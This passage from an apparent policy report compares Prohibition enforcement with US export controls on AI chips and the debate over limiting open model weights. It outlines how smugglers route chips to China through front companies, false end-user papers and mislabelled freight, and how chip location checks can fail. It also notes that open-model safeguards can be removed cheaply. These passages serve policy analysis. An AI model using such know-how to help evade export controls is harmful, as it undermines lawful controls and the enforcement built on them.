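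Acemoglu and Jackson also compare sudden and gradual change. If the legal limit suddenly drops far below what people are used to, the older generation does not report the younger one, because forcing a partner down to the new limit would make the two too different to get along. The young expect this and ignore the law. If lawmakers reach the same limit in small steps, each generation can adjust to the last one, and everyone obeys throughout. The national ban was one more step in Kansas, after forty years of prohibition, but a sudden drop in New York, where enforcement collapsed first. Yet Oregon and Washington had also gone dry in stages, and both had abandoned enforcement by the end of 1932.

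Two further results fit the liquor trade well. The first is that reporting works poorly when lawbreakers can choose one another's company, as buyers and sellers did behind a speakeasy's locked door. The second is that a law that is too strict can weaken other laws. A speakeasy customer who saw a policeman take a bribe or a man get shot could not easily testify without explaining why he was there. Repeal campaigners similarly complained that the ban bred contempt for all law, though they had little evidence beyond anecdotes.

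The model leaves out sellers and prices, and higher prices were one of the main reasons people drank less in the 1920s. Total drinking fell by roughly a third, so the ban did not backfire in the strong sense of increasing drinking. The model is more useful for explaining why extra agents achieved so little in cities where hardly anyone would give them information.

### Harsh penalties and uneven ones

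Officials can also withhold their help. In *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000), the legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that police, prosecutors and jurors want to do their duty but dislike imposing punishments they think excessive. If the penalty is mild, they enforce the law, which gradually teaches people to take the offence seriously. But if the law condemns the offence much more severely than they do, they look for ways to avoid enforcing it. The public then sees offenders go free and concludes that the offence is not so bad, which makes the old norm harder to change.

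Kahan's theory fits the Jones Act of 1929 well, since most prosecutors avoided its harsher penalties by charging the minor offence. It explains the bargain days less well. A $50 fine for a barman was a mild penalty that courts imposed thousands of times a year. It should have worked as a gentle nudge, but it did not make selling liquor shameful. One reason may be that the fines fell on waiters and truck drivers, while their customers, whose opinions mattered more, paid nothing.

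Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, give a similar warning for a different reason. People learn about one another from laws. If lawmakers suddenly raise a penalty, the public may infer that many people are breaking the rule, which makes breaking it less shameful. In such cases, they argue, a softer law can work better.

The legal scholar William Stuntz was more concerned with who gets punished. In a passage from his article *Self-Defeating Crimes* (2000), reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2018), he points out that hardly anyone knows what the criminal code contains. People mostly avoid serious wrongdoing because others think it is wrong. On his account, the code chiefly governs what officials may do and to whom. When legislators ban something that a large part of the public does, police cannot arrest everyone, so they tend to choose people who are easy to catch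 and have little influence. Others notice and begin to see the law as a weapon against certain groups rather than a statement about right and wrong, so a law passed to strengthen a norm may weaken it.

The raids on Italian miners in Illinois and the arrests of Black southerners are the kind of enforcement Stuntz had in mind. His argument also explains how the same law could seem too harsh to some people and too lax to others. But it cannot be tested well against the historical record, because wet cities had more uneven policing, more violence and more immigrants, and any of these could have turned their voters further against the ban.

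### Finland

Finland banned drinks with more than 2% alcohol from June 1919 to April 1932. The Finnish ban had a better claim to popular consent than the American one. Finnish women won the vote in 1906, and the first parliament elected under universal suffrage passed a prohibition law in 1907. The Russian tsar, who then ruled Finland, did not confirm it. Parliament's vote is hard to explain by a narrow electorate or by a lobby's hold on a few marginal districts.

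The results in Finland still resembled those in the United States. Smugglers brought in cheap spirits by sea, much of it from Estonia, and drinkers who had once bought beer turned to strong liquor. In December 1931 the government held an advisory referendum. About 70.5% of voters chose to end the ban, 28% chose to keep it, and only 1.4% chose to allow beer and light wine. Turnout was about 44%. The ban ended a little over three months later, and a state company took over the sale of alcohol. Levine and Reinarman add that the Finns also nationalised the production of spirits, which left private industry less able to oppose later health measures.

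Finland's share for repeal was close to the American 73%, but Finland was also in a deep slump, so its vote cannot separate the effect of the Depression from the effect of living under a ban. The vote is more informative about compromise, because by 1931 almost nobody who voted wanted the middle option. American drys who refused to give way on beer in the 1920s may have assumed that they could do so later, but by the time a ban is unpopular enough to force a concession, its opponents may no longer want one.

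### Laws that changed opinion

A law can work even when it conflicts with local opinion. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of federal civil rights laws in the American South. In the late 1950s racial discrimination was normal there and many white southerners defended it. Federal enforcement changed how people worked, spoke and dealt with one another, though it did not end discrimination. White southerners accepted these laws less than most Americans accepted Prohibition in 1920. But the laws also had determined supporters in the same towns, especially the people harmed by discrimination, who had strong reasons to report violations and bring lawsuits.

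Smoke-free laws are a closer comparison because they restrict a common habit. Acemoglu and Jackson (2014), in a column about their model, note that governments extended these laws gradually, from restaurants, cinemas and bars to offices, and that norms changed in the process. Ireland moved faster, banning smoking in nearly all workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. Fong and colleagues (2006, *Tobacco Control*) surveyed Irish smokers before and after the ban. The share who had seen people smoking inside on their last visit to a pub fell from 98% to 5%, and the share who supported a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%.

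Most of these smokers therefore obeyed the law without agreeing with it, and many came to agree only after they had tried it. In 1920 the drys had hoped Prohibition would change minds in the same way. Some of the change among smokers might have happened anyway, because attitudes to smoking had been hardening for decades. Lane (2023) notes that several scholars think norms often change first and then lead to the law.

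Several differences help explain why smokers in Ireland came to accept their ban when American drinkers did not. An Irish smoker could still buy cigarettes and only had to step outside to smoke them. Smoke is visible, so a publican who allowed it did so in front of witnesses and risked a fine. The other customers also had to breathe it. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a stricter law increases obedience when offenders seriously harm the people near them, because people then prefer to obey the law so that they can report others. A man drinking in a speakeasy did little harm to the other drinkers. He might have badly harmed his wife and children, but a wife who reported him could lose the family's income.

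### Five questions about a new restriction

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any rule that restricts a good that many people want. The questions are this report's own and come from a handful of cases, so they are better for finding a rule's weaknesses than for predicting whether it will survive.

1. **How many people can supply the good?** Congress closed the breweries quickly, but anyone with a kitchen could make wine or run a small still.
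2. **How visible is the supply?** Inspectors could walk into a licensed bar in 1935. In 1925, agents would have had to search thousands of apartments that the Volstead Act mostly kept them out of.
3. **How many people must change their habits, and by how much?** Prohibition asked tens of millions of people to give something up completely. Smoke-free laws also affected millions, but asked much less of each of them.
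4. **Whose cooperation does enforcement need, and what do they gain by giving it?** Sheriffs in wet counties risked losing elections if they enforced the ban. After repeal, a bar owner who obeyed the rules protected his licence.
5. **Can lawmakers amend the rule when its costs appear?** State liquor boards could adjust their rules every year. The Eighteenth Amendment looked so safe from repeal that the drys had little reason to offer even weak beer until they had lost nearly everything else.

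## Limits on AI chips since 2022

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the United States government to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules under a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act. Congress left the specific limits to officials, who have changed them often.

### Four years of changing rules

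The October 2022 rule set ceilings on chip performance that stopped Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, from selling its A100 and H100 in China. Nvidia held 90% of the Chinese market for AI computing before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes as basically the same chips with slower data connections. BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia turned to a weaker chip, the H20. BIS tightened the controls again in December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

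In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licences and also covered some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

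In April 2025 BIS began to require a licence to export the H20 to China. It relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200. A rule followed in January 2026, with conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia could ship to China no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them.

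Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been very small (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing began to let some in that August under its own import licences. Reuters later reported that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026.

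On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) repeats a calculation that puts this limit at about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company that meets reporting requirements. It formally cancels most of the Diffusion Rule.

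The day after BIS released the rule, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China but gave no reason. As of December 2026, Nvidia is barred from selling its newest chips in China. It may sell the H200 there under licence but does not. Two bills for stricter controls, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have bipartisan support in Congress, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

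### How chips reach China

The controls govern sales and do nothing to verify where a chip ends up, as *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, points out. Bootleggers exploited the same weakness in the 1920s, when agents could not trace industrial alcohol beyond the distiller's first sale. A typical smuggling operation has four steps:

1. A front company orders chips or servers. One in Tampa, Florida, called itself Janford Realtor.
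2. The company gives the manufacturer papers that name a customer in a country where no licence is needed.
3. A freight company sends the goods to that country, and a broker there ships them on to China. Smugglers have labelled chips as "adapter modules", tea and toys.
4. Dealers in China sell the chips to AI companies. China does not forbid this trade.

The case against Greg Lui, who owned the California server company Earthmade Computer, follows this pattern. Prosecutors say Earthmade bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million and shipped them to Kuala Lumpur. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that an associate of Lui's soon emailed a Malaysian government official to say all 27 had gone on to China.

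Inspections do not always help. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse three people who worked for the server maker Supermicro of using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector.

A Chinese company can also use a banned chip by renting time on one in another country. The October 2023 rule forbade sending chips abroad "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention rental. Data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Until November 2026, most people in the industry thought rental was lawful.

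### How many chips

In the most detailed estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chips are converted to H100-equivalents by dividing their peak speed by that of an H100.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and its median was about 700,000.

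Both depend on guesses. If 150,000 of the allegedly diverted chips really reached China, and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, as Epoch AI's central estimate assumes, the true total is 600,000. At a detection rate of 10%, the total would be 1.5 million, and at 80% it would be under 190,000. Epoch AI's detection rate is an assumption based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, not a measurement of chip smuggling.

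Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it has found no proof that the missing chips went to China.

Other evidence still points to smuggling on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, though its range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS used dealers' accounts and online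 listings, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so their estimates are not independent.

Epoch AI's figures make it possible to work out how much of China's computing power came from smuggling. The 300,000 allegedly diverted H100-equivalents equal about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. Lawful and domestic supply was therefore about 300,000 ÷ 0.25, or 1.2 million. The smuggled share is

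smuggled chips ÷ (smuggled chips + 1.2 million)

| Epoch AI's estimate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 35% |
| High | 1,600,000 | 57% |

These shares leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even at the lowest share, smuggling is much more important than recorded whiskey shipments from Canada were in the 1920s, when they made up less than 1% of the spirits Americans drank.

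A limit can work despite a large illegal trade, as it did with liquor. Smuggled chips often cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so Chinese buyers get fewer for their money. The median estimate of smuggled computing power is only about 3% of the world's AI total at the end of 2025, or roughly what one American company, xAI, had. The drys wanted people to stop drinking, whereas the chip controls are meant to keep China behind, which they can do even if some chips are smuggled. Smuggling matters less if American capacity grows faster than it does. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped AI chips known as TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, by Epoch AI's count.

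Smuggled chips can still matter if a few leading developers get most of them. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, in The Indian Express, describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

### The main prosecutions

The table combines figures from Epoch AI, the Los Angeles Times and Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026). The figures measure different things, so adding them together would not give a meaningful total.

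| Case | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees, charged March 2026 | About 80,000 chips (Epoch AI's estimate) | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a pass-through company, of which prosecutors traced $510 million to China |
| Earthmade, charged October 2026 | Servers with several kinds of Nvidia chip | More than $300 million |
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | $160 million exported or attempted |
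| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported and 50 H200s stopped | $3.89 million in payments from China |

Epoch AI takes the number of Hao Global's chips from a plea deal. Courts have not yet tested many of the other allegations, and a co-founder of Supermicro has pleaded not guilty.

An export violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so F, the punishment in the model of lawbreaking used earlier, is high. The gain from breaking the rule, b, is also high. One dealer reportedly sold about $50 million worth of chips for $103 million. The chance of punishment, p, depends on a person's place in the supply chain. An exporter in California can go to prison, but a dealer in Shenzhen breaks no Chinese law and is safe as long as he stays out of reach of American courts.

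American juries are less of an obstacle to chip controls than they were to Prohibition, because few jurors have bought a smuggled server or know anyone who has. There are also few enough cases for prosecutors to pursue each one properly, but finding the cases is harder. CNAS put BIS's whole budget at $191 million in 2025 and its enforcement budget at about $55 million. If each officer costs $250,000 a year, including travel and support, the enforcement budget would pay for about 220 people to enforce every American export control, including those on Russia. The Bureau of Prohibition had 2,836 enforcement staff in 1930. BIS has far fewer sellers to watch, but smugglers probably made $140 million from three of the cases CNAS examined.

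CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines. This could make a freight clerk rich for reporting a $100 million illegal shipment of chips, whereas few people gained by reporting a speakeasy.

### Checking where a chip is

Another way to raise p is to have chips report their location. Each chip would use a secret key to sign replies to a trusted server, which would time them. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because the network may be busy. *5G CATS* proposes using mobile phone networks to authorise chips instead.

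The Center for a New American Security wants the US Bureau of Industry and Security to make foreign owners prove regularly that their chips are outside China, as a condition of importing them. A smuggler could keep a chip offline, but investigators would then know which chip was missing and who had bought it. The checks fail if someone can copy a chip's cryptographic key and use it to respond from elsewhere, such as Singapore. They also can't show who is renting the chip. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips.

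In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia answered that its chips had none, and argued that built-in kill switches would give hackers a way in. That argument applies less strongly to a location check, which need not be able to switch a chip off. But Nvidia could lose customers because of the Chinese government's suspicion, even if it is unfounded.

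### Few manufacturers, many middlemen

Chips differ most clearly from liquor in the number of possible suppliers, one of the five questions about a new restriction. Nvidia relies on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make its chips, and the most advanced factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States and its allies restrict the sale of such equipment to China, which has left SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, with older technology. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, would produce only about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output.

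Chips are also easier to count than bottles. They have serial numbers, and a large cluster uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. But chips become hard to follow once they reach middlemen. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3, 2026 that smuggled chips had come "from our customers' customers' customer". Some servers in the Earthmade case contained RTX 4090 cards, which are designed for video games and sold to consumers, so counting data-centre chips would miss them.

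The controls require very few people to change their habits and take nothing from an ordinary American, and senators of both parties support them. The people they restrict most are in China and never had a vote on them. The Chinese government rejects the controls and has warned that more of them would disrupt global supply chains. After the November rule, its commerce ministry promised countermeasures, and China could again use its dominance in rare earth minerals, which American carmakers and defence companies need. China cannot vote the controls away, as a New York drinker in 1925 could hope to do with Prohibition, but it can retaliate, and it can pay for factories to replace the chips it is missing.

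Experience won many Irish smokers over to their smoking ban, but it is unlikely to win China over to the chip controls, because their purpose is to hold China back. Chinese buyers' unwillingness to break the rule (m) is probably close to zero and will stay there. The controls depend almost entirely on manufacturers, other governments and the chance of punishment.

BIS's chip rules have the opposite problem from the Eighteenth Amendment in that they are too easy to change. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the government changed course at least five times, including twice on the H20 and once each on the Diffusion Rule, the H200 and chip rental. It could correct mistakes quickly, but companies had little reason to spend money complying with a rule that might be gone within months.

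### What other governments gain by helping

During Prohibition, states could leave the cost of enforcement to Washington. Malaysia and Singapore have a stronger reason to do so, since the chip controls mainly benefit the United States while their own economies earn money from data centres and trade. Both have still given some help, as has Taiwan. Singapore charged three people over servers worth $390 million, and Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Malaysia said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

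Pressure may explain part of this. In the November rule, Washington warns that it may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion, which gives it leverage it never had over New York in the 1920s. Threats work less well on countries that could attract Chinese investment instead. Smugglers can also move to places not yet on the licence list, much as bootleggers changed their sources. BIS can add countries to the list, but each addition also burdens honest buyers.

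BIS's treatment of rented chips could damage cooperation further. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power. BIS now maintains that supplying chips for rental to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past arrangements contestable. Data-centre owners who relied on the old advice can fairly think that the government has broken its side of the bargain, and in Levi's account people who think this stop complying willingly. BIS has given existing operators 90 days to obtain a licence. If it grants most of these licences, it may keep the operators' goodwill but let Chinese companies go on renting chips.

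### What Nvidia gains by helping

Nvidia is in the best position to detect smuggling because it knows its customers, and it can refuse to sell to them. It placed Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, after Megaspeed resisted inspection of some of its chips. Yet in November 2025 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that the company had found "no diversion" of chips to China, and he did not publicly acknowledge smuggling until the December 2026 hearing, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintains that Nvidia follows the law but cannot control the whole supply chain. That is partly true, but Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether or not someone later smuggles it.

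Huang also spent years lobbying for permission to sell in China. He argues that the controls shut American companies out of a huge market and encourage Chinese companies to develop their own chips. The Institute for Progress replies that Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so American sales would add to China's computing power without displacing Chinese chips. It also argues that the Chinese government will protect its own manufacturers whatever the United States does. China's refusal of many H20s and H200s supports this second argument and weakens Huang's case, since American chips can hardly keep China dependent if its government will not let them in.

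The lobbying had some success inside the government. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. BIS also, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The drys similarly complained in the 1920s that many of the officials in charge of the ban did not believe in it.

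Cooperation costs Nvidia less than it cost the brewers, who lost their whole legal trade. The investment bank Jefferies thought the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said total revenue would not suffer because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If she is right, Nvidia can afford to turn away questionable buyers while chips are scarce. Once supply catches up with demand, each refused order will be a lost sale, and Nvidia will have a stronger reason to ask for looser rules and to question buyers less.

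## Limits on model weights

Smugglers have to obtain another chip for every customer, but they would need to obtain a file of model weights only once, because they could copy it for everyone who asked. When a developer publishes the weights, people can download them without a smuggler.

### Copies that nobody can recall

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive and take a little over six hours to download at one gigabit per second. Many useful models are a hundredth of that size and would take a few minutes.

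Suppose a million people hold a published model and officials delete 99% of the copies. The remaining 10,000 would still work, and their owners could soon replace the rest. If agents had seized 99% of the country's liquor in 1925, most drinkers would have gone without until someone made more.

In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. An investigator would then have to recognise the model as well as find it.

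Developers that keep a model's weights private can withdraw it after release, because customers use it only over the internet. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain export licences before letting any foreigner use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that most of the world lost access within days of the models' release. Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. A similar order could not have withdrawn Kimi K3 once its weights were public, because Moonshot does not control other people's copies.

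### Rules tried and proposed

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being because it found too little evidence to justify limits. It recommended that the government watch for new dangers and act if they appeared. That approach is sensible for most products. Congress could have let brewers sell for another year and then closed them with little added harm. But a later rule on weights covers only later models, so waiting for clear evidence of harm may mean waiting until the harmful model is already public.

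The first American export control on weights, part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, did not apply to open models. It covered only "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Companies needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and by default BIS would refuse licences outside a short list of allied countries. The control also covered weights that foreign companies trained in data centres built around American chips.

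Companies had 120 days to comply. As that period was ending, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left its text in force. A year later the Government Accountability Office concluded that this announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS formally removed the control on weights on November 19, 2026. The control had been law for 22 months, and BIS had never enforced it.

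Closed weights can also be stolen. Their size provides some protection, because a developer can limit how fast data leaves its network. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about 260 days to copy out a file as large as Kimi K3. This limit does not stop an employee who can attach a drive to the right machine, so developers also have to restrict access to the weights. The government's January 2026 rule on H200 chips adds a small safeguard by requiring cloud companies to promise not to transfer weights that customers train on those chips.

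None of this prevents distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The developer needs only customer accounts, not access to the weights. The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers did this through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. But before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, foreigners could lawfully use Fable only for a few days in June and from July 1. Moonshot may have used Fable's answers late in training, but it had little time to build a model on them.

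After Kimi K3 appeared, senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with those makers. The officials backed off after an outcry from the technology industry, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times reporting. A blacklist alone would probably have achieved little. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, and has continued to publish weights.

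Officials have gone further in restricting what the government itself uses. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order made public in October 2026 bars the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from federal civilian systems. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November the House committees proposed banning all Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Unlike the Volstead Act, these measures target users rather than suppliers. This is more practical here because the suppliers are in China and the government can inspect its own offices.

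Two bills in Congress would also affect open models. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most advanced models. It would fine them up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Developers can't slow or shut down copies of a model once they have published its weights, so the bill would effectively ban publishing the weights of any model it covered. It may cover few open models, because it applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from advanced AI systems. The other bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

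### The case for limits and the people against them

People who want limits mainly fear misuse. A company can refuse dangerous requests to a closed model and ban the users who make them. The House committees estimate that a user can remove an open model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. That shows criminals find open models useful, though they might have succeeded without one.

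The committees also worry about dependence on China. They compare open models to the cheap Huawei equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. An American open model would address this worry about who supplies the weights, but it would not reduce misuse.

Many businesses now rely on open weights. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among models. Its customers are unusually willing to switch models, so the share across the whole economy is probably much lower. Airbnb has built Alibaba's models into its customer support, and the coding company Cursor built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi. National AI projects in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore have also started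 from Alibaba's Qwen models.

Low prices are a large part of the appeal of open-weight models. Any company with servers can offer one, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains. Researchers value open weights because they can examine how a model behaves and look for flaws without its developer's permission.

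In July 2026, 25 companies, investors and foundations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter against "premature restrictions". They argued that limits would weaken competition and drive innovation overseas, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. But according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models.

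Companies on both sides have money at stake. Cheap Chinese models put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, while Microsoft and Google sell access to open models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". The companies may still be right about the danger, but their financial interests make their statements poor evidence of it. The Chinese experts whom Zhang quotes in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, also have an interest in saying that a ban would not halt China's progress.

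Defenders of open-weight models are much better organised than drinkers were before 1920. They include some of the richest companies in the world, and they got the administration to back down within weeks.

### What the lag means for a ban by one country

How much a limit can achieve depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. The first two estimates below come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body.

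| Estimate | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open models in general | about 4 |

The estimates come from different tests and models, so they do not show that the lag halved within a year. The lag also varies by skill. In the summer, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking. But the House committees report that in September an American developer judged Zhipu's newest model to be about as good at building complete cyber exploits as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer may have had commercial reasons to stress the danger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology rated the Zhipu model the most capable open model yet at cyber tasks, but that is a weaker claim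 than saying it matched Mythos Preview.

Suppose a closed American model gains a dangerous ability in January. Without a ban, an American company would publish equally capable weights in May, and a Chinese company would do so in July. A United States ban on publication would delay public access to the ability by two months. If the Chinese company would have published first, the ban would cause no delay. The second case is closer to the situation in late 2026, since the House committees themselves found that the United States had no competitive open alternative to the Chinese models.

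A ban on using Chinese model weights in America would do even less to stop misuse, because hackers in other countries could keep using them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* makes this objection and adds that open models also help defenders. The ban could still protect American companies from hidden flaws in the models they run.

Keeping the most advanced weights closed gains some time. Four to eight months is long enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws a new model can find, if they get access to it first. The delay is much less useful against dangers that nobody can patch, such as help with making a weapon.

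China could impose a far more effective limit on open models than the United States could, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading ones. The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. But its current policy is to build an open-source system with "international influence", and Chinese developers have little reason to oppose that.

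### Private stocks

Any rule on possessing weights would have to deal with copies people already had, just as Congress had to deal with liquor already in people's cellars. The Volstead Act exempted that liquor. A similar exemption for weights would be hard to police, since a new copy looks the same as an old one and a renamed model may have no clear history. Without an exemption, officials would have to search private computers for files that were legal when people downloaded them. Like people who drank quietly in the 1920s, someone who quietly kept a copy at home would run almost no risk of punishment.

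Home winemaking during Prohibition is also a close parallel to publishing model weights. A grape brick, which was a block of concentrated grape juice, was lawful and harmless until the buyer added water and let it ferment. A published model may likewise refuse dangerous requests until someone who downloads it removes the safeguards, which takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch.

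But a private stock of liquor runs out. A household with 1,000 bottles that drinks two a week will finish them in less than ten years, and must then find a bootlegger or stop drinking. A weights file lasts as long as someone keeps a copy. The model does become outdated, so most businesses would eventually want a better one if no one published new weights. A criminal might be satisfied with the old model for much longer if it still did the one thing he needed.

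### Where a limit could work

Only a few organisations can afford the training runs that produce new frontier weights, so the best time to intervene is before release. Early controls can still fail, however. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that a White House official says Moonshot built Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips, though Nvidia's chief executive disagrees. If the official is right, the chip controls may have made the model more expensive but did not prevent it.

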